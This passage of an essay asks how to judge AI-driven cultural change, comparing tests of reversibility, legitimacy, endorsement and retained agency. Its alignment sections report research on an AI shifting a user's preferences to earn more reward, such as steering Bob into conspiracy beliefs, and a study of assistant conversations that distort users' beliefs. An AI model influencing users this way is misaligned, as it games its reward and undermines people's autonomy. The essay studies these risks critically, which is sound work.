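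The articles used "irreversible" in two main senses. In the relative sense, a change cannot be reversed within a period that matters to humans, but nature might reverse it over a longer one. In the categorical sense, a change can never be reversed, as when a species goes extinct.

Some cultural losses are categorical too. If the last speaker of a language dies and nobody has recorded or described it, nobody can bring it back. People were able to revive Hebrew because its texts had survived. So even a yes-or-no test can separate some cultural changes from others if it is applied to particular features instead of whole cultures.

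Buhr and colleagues quote two definitions of irreversibility in the relative sense from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In its fifth assessment report, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change did. In its sixth, it is irreversible if recovery takes substantially longer than the timescale of interest.

Neither definition makes every change irreversible, but the two can give different results for East German attitudes to the welfare state, which formed over about 45 years of Communism. Under the fifth report's definition, the change was reversible if those attitudes converge with West German ones as quickly as Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln first estimated, but irreversible if some gaps last another two centuries, as the later projections implied. Under the sixth report's definition, even 20 years might be too long for a government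 planning its next budget, but acceptable to one designing pensions for people now at school.

The panel counts only recovery through natural processes, but a culture recovers only through what people do, so a cultural version would have to count human effort. Regulators would have to decide how much effort to allow. The revival of Hebrew as a spoken language, for example, took decades of it. They would also have to choose a timescale. Buhr and colleagues note that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political" horizon of less than a hundred years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years, and they argue that the choice should be open to democratic debate.

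### How art conservators answered the same complaint

Art conservators have had a very similar argument about paintings, pottery and furniture. The American Institute for Conservation's code of ethics includes a "principle of reversibility", which tells conservators to avoid materials that might become dangerous to remove and techniques whose results later conservators couldn't undo if they wanted to. One reason is that conservators' views change. In Designing Buildings' *Reversibility in conservation ethics*, the heritage consultant Alfie Robinson describes how earlier conservators enthusiastically stripped frescoes from walls and attached them to canvas, which now looks reckless.

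The complaint was that no treatment is completely reversible. Schniewind illustrates this with a drop of water on a piece of unfinished wood. The water evaporates, but it may leave a stain, because it has carried dissolved substances to the surface, and a rough patch where it made the fibres swell. The wood's moisture content may also differ very slightly from before. Schniewind also noticed that the profession's codes presented reversibility as something to aim for, while conservators tended to talk about it as an absolute requirement.

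In experiments, treatments that could not be fully reversed differed greatly in how much could be removed. Appelbaum (1987), in *Criteria for Treatment*, cites a test by C. V. Horie in which modern earthenware absorbed a resin and then spent eight hours in a solvent extractor. About half of the resin remained. Schniewind treated decayed wood with a different resin, which added an average of 23.6 percent to its weight. He estimated that after four days of extraction, the remaining resin was about 0.5 percent of the wood's weight, roughly a fiftieth of what had gone in. The two tests used different materials and extraction times, so they do not show which resin is better. Appelbaum also points out that most real objects could not survive long exposure to solvents. But a conservator choosing a treatment would want to know whether a later colleague could remove half of it or nearly all of it.

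Appelbaum responded by defining reversibility less strictly. A treatment is reversible if a later conservator can return the object to a state in which the choices of treatment are "as broad as they were" beforehand, even if the object is not identical to what it was. She also thought that reversibility came in degrees, depending on how much time, trouble and risk to the object it would take to undo the treatment.

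Some useful treatments fail even this looser standard. A conservator may inject warm gelatin under loose flakes of paint to hold them down, and once the paint is flat, nobody can reach the gelatin to remove it. For such cases Appelbaum proposed "re-treatability", which concerns whether a future conservator could repeat the treatment or use another material with the first still in place, and whether they could learn from written records what their predecessor had done. She thought re-treatability was often more helpful than reversibility for evaluating treatments.

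In 1999, the British Museum held a conference in London called "Reversibility: Does It Exist?" Carroll's *Call for papers* (1998) invited contributors to question "accepted dogma". The British Museum's *Conference on reversibility* lists papers called "Reversibility: a questionable philosophy" and "Paper and imperfect reversibility" in the programme. More recently, the private conservator Rhiannon Piper reports on her page *The Importance of Retreatability in Painting Conservation* that many of her colleagues prefer to speak of retreatability because absolute reversibility is rarely possible.

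Appelbaum dropped the demand for an identical object and accepted that an irreversible treatment is sometimes the best one. She kept the obligation to make treatments as easy to undo as possible, and applied it most strictly to cosmetic additions such as varnish, which conservators should be able to remove without weakening the object. She allowed that strength might matter more in a repaired glass or ceramic joint, because a failed joint could seriously damage the object.

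Robinson wants people who look after historic buildings to adopt similar distinctions. He compares scrapping an original Georgian door with adding an enormous, badly designed extension. The extension may do more harm to the building's appearance, but a later owner can remove it, whereas nobody can recover the original door. He complains that English planning policy doesn't recognise this difference. He would like officials to consider whether harm is irreversible, easily reversible, or reversible only in principle, as well as how much harm there is.

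The critic could accept all this and point out that Appelbaum's looser standard is closer to retained agency than to a return to the past, because it concerns what people will be able to do next. But protecting a culture is harder than conserving a painting. A later conservator can compare the painting with old photographs and decide what to restore. When a culture changes, the people who would have to decide what to restore change with it, and they may no longer want what they have lost.

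## Legitimacy as the replacement test

When a change in culture also changes what people want, they may never agree on whether it was for the better, because grandparents judge it by the old values and grandchildren by the new ones. A legitimacy test depends instead on how the change came about. Under this test, a change is legitimate if the people affected could shape, refuse or redirect it, so nobody has to decide first whether the new culture is better.

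### Freedom to say yes or no

This way of judging cultural change is older than the worry about AI. In the 1990s, political philosophers disagreed about whether governments should protect minority cultures from disappearing. Jeremy Waldron objected in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) that people who want to preserve a culture often pick a favourite "snapshot" of it and insist that it last, whatever happens around it. Cultures ordinarily grow, merge and fade, so a government that enforced the snapshot would damage the culture's ability to adapt.

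In *Multiculturalism*, Jürgen Habermas made a related objection to Charles Taylor, who thought that a liberal state could make a particular culture's survival one of its goals. Habermas argued that a state can't preserve a culture the way conservationists preserve a species, because a tradition lasts only if the people who grow up in it become convinced that it is worth continuing. The state can help by making sure that they can grow up in it without discrimination. But guaranteeing the tradition's survival would take away its members' "freedom to say yes or no". Habermas applied this even to fairly closed communities such as the Pennsylvania Amish, whose children, he argued, must be able to learn from other traditions or leave.

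He did not conclude that all cultural loss was acceptable. In his account, modernization crushed the ways of life of Europe's rural labourers, and many of them had no committed defenders. He also thought endangered indigenous peoples had special moral claims to support, because a majority culture had appropriated their country. So a government may owe more to a people whose land others took than to one whose younger members lost interest in its customs, even if both cultures are shrinking equally fast.

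Scheffler (2009, first published 2007) applied similar reasoning to immigrants and their hosts in *Immigration and the significance of culture*. He argued that immigration inevitably changes both groups, and that neither has a general right to keep its culture as it was. People can still preserve a tradition, but they do so by extending it creatively.

All three philosophers support the critic's view that returning to an earlier state, or never leaving it, is a poor aim for a culture. But they were arguing against compulsory preservation, and it doesn't follow that the difficulty of undoing a change is irrelevant. Habermas wanted later generations to have other traditions to turn to, and they would have fewer if some had vanished beyond recovery.

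### Three people who come to love jazz

The AI researcher Nora Ammann has developed a version of this idea for individual values. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, she argues that people's values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

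Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. An election can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins. Similarly, she wants to judge how someone came to hold a value without judging the value itself. Her main examples are three people who all end up loving jazz.

Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves the music as much as the friend who took him does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Both acquire the same taste, so the difference between them must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann focuses on how far the person directed the change, and whether they could still slow, halt or redirect it once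 it had begun. Daniel could have stopped at any time. Elsa may have gone to the first meetings freely, but the cult then used her psychology against her.

Finley has no particular opinion of jazz until a recommender system starts suggesting videos about it. Within a few weeks, Finley is obsessed. Unlike Daniel, Finley never set out to appreciate jazz. The company behind the system chose the videos mainly to make money, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing. But nobody drugged or coerced Finley, who could have closed the app. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. That is a problem for using her account to judge AI-made culture, because most of the relevant changes are probably more like Finley's than Elsa's.

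Ammann calls her account provisional and wants to test it on parenting and education. One commenter raised the harder case of someone who would approve of a change, both now and on fuller reflection, but can't safely interrupt it, like a person crossing a hanging bridge who would risk injury by stopping halfway. She found the example compelling but kept her view, accepting that it would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful without giving them a way to back out. She thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk far worse outcomes.

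### When AI systems prevent change

Ammann's second risk is that AI systems could prevent legitimate changes in people's values. She regards this as a harm because people who cannot develop new values have less control over their lives. She also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

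The mechanism she describes comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who calls it "value collapse". When people turn a value into an explicit measure, they focus on what it captures and gradually stop noticing the rest. A student who works for a high grade average may lose sight of curiosity or wisdom, which the average barely reflects. The student is then also less likely to discover that the average was a poor measure.

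AI systems could strengthen this effect. Suppose a firm uses one to screen job applications against its existing criteria. A human recruiter might see an unusual candidate and realise that the firm had been looking for the wrong kind of person. The AI system would screen that candidate out, and the firm would miss the chance to learn. Similarly, an AI assistant that suggested new hobbies based entirely on what its user already liked would be unlikely to suggest anything that could change those likes.

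These are imagined cases, and Ammann does not claim that AI systems must work this way. Engineers could build an assistant that deliberately suggested unfamiliar things, and she thinks AI might even help people refine their values.

The second risk does show an advantage of legitimacy over the reversibility test. If recommender systems held a country's tastes still for thirty years, a regulator who looked only for changes that people could not undo would find no change to examine. To recognize the harm, the regulator would have to count the other ways tastes could have developed in those years as an irreversible loss, as Sunstein's reasoning about delay allows. On Ammann's account, the regulator could recognize the harm without this step.

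### Changes that nobody chose

Daniel is one person with a project, but cultures mostly change because many people act for separate reasons. There is often no one to hold responsible for the change and no moment when anyone could have consented to it.

Will Kymlicka, a leading defender of minority rights, considered it proper for a culture's character to change through its members' choices, but thought it different when outsiders' choices threatened its survival. In *Rethinking Culture*, the political theorist Alan Patten (2011) considers whether this distinction could separate cultures that change from cultures that disappear, and finds a counterexample in the work of John Terborgh. Misael belongs to the Machiguenga, a people of the Peruvian Amazon, and is legendary for his skill with a bow. He moves his family to a river town with a better school, where he has to take menial work and his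 children will grow up among Spanish speakers. If enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture will disappear within a generation or two because of its own members' choices.

It is hard to say whether such a loss is legitimate. Suppose a village school has 100 pupils and will close if fewer than 60 remain. The first 41 pupils leave because their families prefer the town. The school then closes, and the other 59 have to leave too or go without schooling. The first families were free to stay, and no outsider imposed the closure. But the remaining families could not refuse it, and nobody asked the villagers whether they wanted to keep their school.

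The same thing could happen with the machine-written letters imagined earlier. Each sender chooses to use an AI system, but people who valued letters as a sign of effort have no say in whether letters remain one.

It can also be unclear whose consent to seek. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on culture notes that one person can belong to Canadian, Ottawan, Jewish and academic culture at once. A legitimate decision by one of these groups may change another that had no part in it.

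Patten's own solution replaces choice with control. He argues that a culture continues as long as its existing members control the socialization of newcomers, meaning the schools, families, workplaces and media that form their beliefs. Those beliefs can change enormously. Quebec was transformed during the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, but French-speaking Quebecers had brought up the generation responsible, and that generation brought up the next. The Machiguenga who move to town, by contrast, lose control over how newcomers are socialized.

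This is a test of whether a culture has continued, which is a separate question from legitimacy, because a culture can end legitimately if its members freely give up control. But it suggests that when no one in particular brought about a change, we should look at who runs the institutions that form the next generation. On Patten's definition, a group controls an institution if its members hold most of the important positions, or if most of the other participants already come from the group. The second condition makes sense for schools, because pupils influence one another, but it seems too easy to meet when the institution is an AI tutor. A foreign company could decide everything the tutor taught, and a community would still count as in control as long as all the pupils were its own children.

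### How much of history would pass

Much of the culture that people now value would fail a strict legitimacy test. Patten describes how states built national cultures by choosing an official language, imposing a school system, conscripting young men and funding broadcasters. Some took children from minority families and put them in residential schools, which he notes falls within the Genocide Convention's definition of genocide. Migration, new roads and economic change also broke up local cultures, often without anyone intending it.

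Hanson's (2012) argument about generations extends this to almost all of history. Commenting on Muehlhauser and Salamon's essay *Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that people now see more change in a lifetime, because change has sped up and lives have not become shorter. Older generations are therefore more likely to live alongside younger, more powerful ones whose values they dislike.

In *ai fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson guesses that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, and he partly credits progress to their ignorance. He cites the public's response to nuclear power about fifty years ago, when people formed an unusually vivid picture of a nuclear-powered future and effectively voted no, and a similar, more recent response to human genetic engineering. Two refusals are weak support for a claim about most of history, and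 people have also campaigned for large changes, such as votes for women. But if Hanson is even partly right, a test that required informed consent would have blocked many changes that people now welcome.

Hanson's argument is mainly about whether people can control the values of their successors, and it is doubtful that they have any right to. A grandmother who dislikes her grandchildren's opinions has not suffered an injustice just because she couldn't prevent them. On Habermas's view, the grandchildren ought to be free to reject her traditions. But the grandchildren may have had little say in those opinions either, which is a problem for a legitimacy test. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarises Hanson as arguing that human values changed mainly through competition, chance, and economic, social and technological developments, and less through rational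 reflection.

Even a reversal can happen without anyone choosing it. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz retells a conversation in which Hanson claims that growing wealth has weakened the pressures that once made people adopt farmers' values. Hanson thinks people are now partly returning to foragers' values, with more democracy, travel and art in their private lives, although they still accept hierarchy and obedience at work. This history is sweeping and disputable, but if it is correct, a very large cultural change is partly reversing, and the reversal is no more legitimate than the change was.

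In the same conversation, the AI researcher Katja Grace distinguishes what she enjoys from what she wants the world to be like. She wouldn't mind losing her taste for broccoli if she still had food she liked, but she wouldn't want to lose the underlying value. A defender of legitimacy could use this distinction to ignore changes of taste and require consent only for deeper changes. But someone would then have to decide which values are deep, and the critic objected to reversibility because a judgment of this kind, rather than reversibility itself, was determining the verdict.

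One could also accept that nearly all of history fails the test and conclude that history went badly. Carlsmith makes a similar argument. Suppose human values would drift, even without AI, until our descendants created a world we considered worthless. That would give someone who cares about the future a reason to want more control over it, not a reason to worry less about AI. Likewise, a standard of legitimacy could be morally correct even if hardly any change had ever met it. But a regulator with limited time could not use it as a yes-or-no test to decide which changes to examine first.

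Ammann concedes that nobody can judge legitimacy from outside the history that formed their values. She puts her hope in processes that occasionally push people past the limits of their current outlook.

### Legitimacy in degrees

The obvious way to rescue the test is to treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, which Ammann explicitly allows. Residential schools were less legitimate than compulsory lessons in a national language, and those were less legitimate than the appeal of a better school to Misael's family. A regulator could compare changes by how many of the people affected could refuse, what they would have lost by refusing, and how early they could have changed the outcome. This would distinguish the three cases even though the old culture may disappear in all of them.

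A defender of reversibility can also appeal to differences of degree. The loss of spoken Hebrew, for example, was much easier to repair than the loss of a language that nobody recorded. If such differences make legitimacy useful despite history's poor record, they make reversibility useful too.

A strict legitimacy test is only slightly more informative than a strict test of return, because it still flags nearly everything. Daniel's new love of jazz passes it, and so, perhaps, do some larger changes that people argued over and voted for, whereas no whole culture passes a strict test of return. The critic may still prefer legitimacy because coercion seems worse than permanence. This is a respectable moral argument, but it doesn't depend on the premise that all cultural change is irreversible.

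### Turning back partway

Ammann's account also contains a form of reversibility. If Daniel can redirect the process after two weeks, he can stop going to concerts and let his interest fade, whereas Elsa can't, or only with great difficulty. Judging how far a person could redirect a change means asking how hard it would have been to turn back at each stage, which is very close to asking how hard it would have been to undo the change so far.

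People can lose this kind of reversibility before they use it. Suppose a new habit becomes very hard to give up after five years because schools and employers have reorganised around it. If people take three years to notice what they are losing, they have two years to turn back. If AI systems spread the habit so quickly that it becomes entrenched in two and a half years, people notice the loss six months too late, even though nobody has coerced them. Sahoo's claim that cultural losses are hard to notice therefore matters for legitimacy too, as does the concern about speed that Sahoo attributes to Kulveit and colleagues.

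Legitimacy and reversibility still differ once a change is complete. If a government forces every shop to replace its signs, its successor might let the shops put the old ones back within a month. The forced change was illegitimate but easy to undo. An adult who takes reading lessons can quit at any point, but someone who has learned to read can hardly go back to seeing print as meaningless marks. This change is legitimate and close to permanent, and few people would think it called for caution. But most people learn to read as children, because adults make them, and they have little power to refuse. A strict legitimacy test would count against those lessons unless people's approval years later can make up for their lack of choice at the time.

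## Endorsement as the replacement test

Under an endorsement test, a cultural change is acceptable if the people who undergo it approve of it, even if they had little say in it and could never undo it. The test can count approval that comes later. Few adults regret being made to learn to read, for example, and this can count in favour of the lessons.

The endorsement test suits a critic of the reversibility test because it lets the people who have to live in the culture judge the change. But a cultural change can also alter what people approve of, so their judgment may depend on when someone asks them.

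### Approval before, after and on reflection

If people have to approve of a change beforehand, nobody can impose an unwanted culture on them. But they can only judge the change by the standards they already have, and they have to guess what it will be like. Like a strict legitimacy test, this version would probably have blocked many changes that people now welcome. It would also have let through changes that people wanted and then regretted.

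A test based on later approval permits the reading lessons and rules out changes that people regret. It also permits Elsa's jazz cult, as long as its members go on loving jazz. The result can depend on whether someone asks after a month or after twenty years, when the people who lost most may have died or moved away.

A more demanding version of the test depends on what people would think of the change if they knew how it had come about and considered it carefully. A change would fail if people like it only because someone deceived them, and pass if they dislike it only because of a false rumour.

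The philosopher John Christman proposed a historical test of autonomy that includes reflection, and Mele (2020) quotes its conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. Under this test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Their lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational.

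Elsa fails this test because the cult's drugs and psychological techniques inhibited her reflection. Finley came to love jazz through a recommender system and probably paid no attention to how this happened. To apply the test, we would have to work out whether Finley would have resisted after learning how and why the company chose the videos. Ammann's criterion instead depends on whether Finley could have redirected the change.

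It may be very hard to know what someone would have resisted. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, considers the worry that this kind of reflection takes more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Finley would have to reconstruct a few weeks of watching videos, while a population judging a change in its culture might have to reconstruct several decades.

### When the culture supplies the standards

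In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called preferences adaptive when people unknowingly stop wanting what they cannot have. Suppose concerts disappear from a town because AI-made music is so much cheaper, and the residents say they never much enjoyed concerts anyway. Reopening a concert hall would test whether they mean it. If they flock to it, their earlier approval of the change was probably resignation. If nobody in the town can play an instrument any more, this test is impossible.

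People's preferences can also change while all their options remain open, as Finley's did. Asking whether they approve of their new preferences may not help much, because the same influence could have produced the approval. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that people's higher-order desires, their desires about which desires to have, may also be products of indoctrination. Hyun therefore holds that autonomy requires authentic values, which have a history free of coercion and manipulation. Endorsement then depends partly on legitimacy, because we have to know how people acquired their standards before we can trust their approval.

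In the cultural version of this difficulty, which Sahoo calls the "reflexivity problem", people mistake a harmful drift for a change in their own tastes. Sahoo infers that public consultations, consumer boycotts and elections are not enough to protect a culture, because they all rely on people noticing that something is wrong. The citizens' assemblies Sahoo proposes would therefore set rules for new kinds of AI system before companies release those systems.

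Sahoo argues for the reflexivity problem but doesn't measure how often people fail to notice such a drift. The strongest form of the argument would also be hard to test. If nobody complained about a change, people might have lost the standards they needed to criticize it, or the change might be harmless. The problem isn't special to AI either, since every culture has formed the standards of the people who grew up in it. But even a partial loss of critical standards can cause trouble for an endorsement test.

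Suppose people in a town spend 10 hours a week with friends and 2 hours on entertainment. AI systems then take over much of the housework and tailor entertainment to each resident. Ten years later, people spend 3 hours a week with friends and 14 on entertainment. The value they place on an hour with friends has fallen from 3 points to 1, and the value they place on an hour of entertainment has risen from 1 point to 2.

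| | Old week | New week |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the old standards | 32 | 23 |
| Score by the new standards | 14 | 31 |

The old standards reject the change and the new ones approve it. Nobody has miscalculated, and the disagreement doesn't require a false belief about either week.

The two sets of scores have no common unit, so someone has to decide how much each set of standards should count before we add them together. If we add the scores as they are, the new week wins by 54 points to 46. If we first triple the scores from the old standards, which doesn't change how those standards rank the two weeks, the old week wins by 110 to 100.

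### Eight ways to count changing preferences

AI researchers face the same problem when they train a system to do what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should obey the earlier Alice or the later one, and even less clear when the assistant has spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health because that makes her easier to satisfy.

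Researchers often model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state *s*, takes an action *a* and reaches a new state *s*′. A fixed reward function scores the step, and the system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with one that depends on the person's "cognitive state" θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's evaluations:

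*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ)

The system's actions can change θ as well as *s*, so a designer who wants to add up the rewards has to decide which θ to use to score each step.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, Bob would score this at −100, but one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score it at +100. If the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, the first exposure counts as −100 and every later one as +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so if leaving Bob alone scores zero, the system does better by converting him.

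This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way switch from the first to the second. If the average long-run reward available after the switch is higher than the best available without it, a system that maximises reward as the person feels it has an incentive to make the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead.

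They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose standards count:

| Objective | Standards that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standards at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's standards at the end | Permits any influence that people end up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's standards at the start | Can lock in those standards, or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
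| Natural shifts reward | The standards the person would have had without the AI system | Can still encourage unwanted influence, and gives up on improving those standards |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current standards, which the system must not influence | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current standards, one step ahead | Can still encourage influence, and makes the system less capable |
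| Privileged reward | One set of standards that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the standards |
| ParetoUD | Every set of standards the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Initial reward corresponds roughly to approval before a change, and final reward to approval after it. Under final reward, the system would convert Bob even if it could act only once. Approval on informed reflection resembles privileged reward, because the designer has to decide what counts as that kind of reflection.

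The last objective, ParetoUD, starts from the requirement that the system's policy should be "unambiguously desirable". For every θ that the person could reach, the policy must do at least as well as inaction:

expected reward(policy; θ) ≥ expected reward(inaction; θ)

Among the policies that pass, the designer then looks for one that no other policy can beat for one θ without doing worse for another. In the town, the new week fails because it scores 23 by the old standards, down from 32. If people had kept their 10 hours with friends and used the time saved on housework for 6 more hours of entertainment, their week would have passed by both standards, scoring 38 by the old ones and 26 by the new ones.

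But agreement of this kind gets harder to find as the number of possible standards grows. A policy fails if it is unacceptable under any outlook that people could come to hold, including Bob's as a conspiracy theorist. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

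Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. Their model also leaves out preferences about how one's preferences should change, such as a wish never to acquire a taste through deception. The objectives can fail even though the model assumes that the designer knows people's standards and how they will change, so the difficulty is not just a shortage of information. Real designers know much less. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences should count.

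### Adding limits to approval

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, have since tried to get further. They think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that AI systems inevitably influence what people want. Their alternative is to let a system pursue a person's well-being within several limits on how it may change that person. One of them is "reflective endorsement":

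*D*(τ; θ*ₜ*) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ*ₜ* is the person's preferences at the end, and *D* measures how dissatisfied the person is in hindsight. *D* must not exceed a tolerance ε.

Bob would easily meet this condition, because by the end he likes conspiracy theories. The formula uses only his final preferences, so it has the same weakness as final reward. Kanwal and Tran rely on other limits to catch such cases. One restricts how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention. Another forbids the system to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, converting Bob breaks the second limit, even if he approves of the change afterwards.

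The town is a harder case, because nobody there has to believe anything false and tastes may shift only slightly each month. Whether the change is acceptable depends on how much total influence the designer allows. Kanwal and Tran don't specify that limit or the baseline. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Someone still has to make these value judgments, though the proposal makes them easier to see and argue about.

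The reflexivity problem has a partial answer. People have several layers of preference, from passing wants to goals, identities and long-standing values, and these can conflict. Someone whose appetite for entertainment has doubled may still value friendship and be uneasy about neglecting it. As long as the deeper layers change more slowly, people can use them to criticise changes in the others.

### What users of an AI assistant approve of

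The best evidence on how approval works in practice comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a user: by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgments, or leading them to act against their own values.

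The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. AI models read them to protect privacy. A small model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation set, more than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

The team could usually measure only the potential for disempowerment, since a transcript rarely shows what a user values or does next. The most common of the three severe forms was severe potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At an assumed 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less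 than 1 percent of those about software development.

Some transcripts also contained signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of transcripts, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018 percent they had apparently acted against their values. The second group included people who sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following advice may not return to the conversation to say so.

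To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms of disempowerment, interactions with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted value judgments that were not their own. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret.

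A thumbs up is a very limited kind of endorsement. It comes from people who chose to leave a rating, applies to a whole conversation, and records what they thought around the time they had it. They couldn't compare the conversation with one in which Claude had challenged them. The way researchers ask can also affect the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found in experiments that changes to the interface and to people's training altered the preferences they expressed. And a user who likes being told what to do may sincerely want to defer, which Sharma and colleagues don't regard as harmful in itself.

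The ratings are still good evidence that people can approve of an exchange that has misled them. They are weaker evidence about culture, because they concern separate conversations and not what a community comes to value. They also don't prove that training on human approval must make AI systems more disempowering. The team tested this with a preference model, which predicts what people will like and is used to help train the assistant. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the answers the model scored highest didn't make such replies much more or less common.

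### Overruling what people value now

A defender of endorsement can reply that the right measure is approval on informed reflection, not a thumbs up. The people who regretted sending Claude's messages condemned what had happened once they saw the results, and many of those who adopted false beliefs might do the same if they learned the facts. The endorsement test therefore doesn't excuse everything that people like.

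The defender can also argue that reversing a change people endorse would be paternalistic. If the town's residents understand how their tastes changed and still prefer the new week, an official who restored the old one would be imposing standards they no longer hold, and treating the town's earlier values as the real ones just because they came first. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that an AI assistant that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering the user, even if the change is well intended.

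Paternalism isn't always wrong. Kanwal and Tran point out that public health campaigns try to change people's preferences about smoking, and that schools try to teach tolerance and self-control. But smokers often want to quit, so a campaign can appeal to something they already value. It is harder to justify overruling people who still don't want to quit after careful thought.

Sahoo's plan to set rules before companies release a system also risks locking in the values people have beforehand, because it gives those values priority, much as initial reward does. Sahoo wants assemblies to meet every 18 months and revise their mandates, partly because asking what a community's values are can freeze an identity that its members still dispute. This helps if members can change their minds between meetings. But as Carroll and colleagues note about retraining AI systems, asking again doesn't necessarily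 undo lock-in, because people whose preferences a system has already fixed may repeat them.

### Approval that nobody can withdraw

Suppose the town's residents reflect carefully and decide that the change was a mistake. By then, they may be unable to do anything about it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a society in which people keep their votes and formal authority, but AI systems make the decisions that matter and people have lost the expertise to challenge them. People in that society could withdraw their approval without changing anything. The scenario is speculative, and Sahoo supports it with a simulation, not observations.

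Their approval could still be sincere and well informed. Someone can be glad that their grandparents emigrated, even though the move cannot be reversed, and adults can be glad that they learned to read. Such judgments are some evidence of whether a change was good for people.

Approval can also serve as permission, and then it matters whether people could have withheld it. If a company would keep running a system whatever its users decided, their agreement does not authorise the company to run it. A critic who prefers endorsement because it puts people in charge of their culture needs this kind of approval, so they need at least some changes to be reversible, or possible to stop.

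Even as a judgment, approval is less informative when people have no alternative, because they may have adapted to what they cannot change. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Anyone who took their ordinary use of Facebook as approval would have missed these effects. The researchers could discover them because people could still live without the site, though the experiment couldn't show what life would be like if everybody else left too.

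## Retained agency as the replacement test

A critic who chooses retained agency as the test accepts any cultural change that leaves people able to examine their culture and change it. A country could lose its religion, its national sport and its traditional music without any need for special caution, provided its people could still decide to do something else. Ammann's legitimacy criterion depends on whether people could redirect a change under way, whereas retained agency depends on what they can do afterwards. A change can therefore pass this test even if a government forced it on people, or fail even if everybody chose it freely.

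The test seems to avoid the main difficulty with endorsement. In the town where people came to value entertainment more and friends less, a regulator would only have to find out whether residents could go back to seeing more of their friends if they wanted to. It wouldn't have to decide whether the old standards or the new ones matter more.

### Changing one's mind, alone and in company

The idea has roots in liberal political philosophy. John Rawls wanted a just society to be fair to people with very different conceptions of the good, or views about what makes a life worth living. In 1980 he wrote that citizens are "capable of revising and changing" these views on reasonable grounds (quoted in *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered*). He also held that a just society should give people a fair share of "primary goods", such as basic liberties and income, which are useful whatever they turn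 out to want. Callan (2016) explains that these goods help people choose their ends and revise them if they come to think they chose badly.

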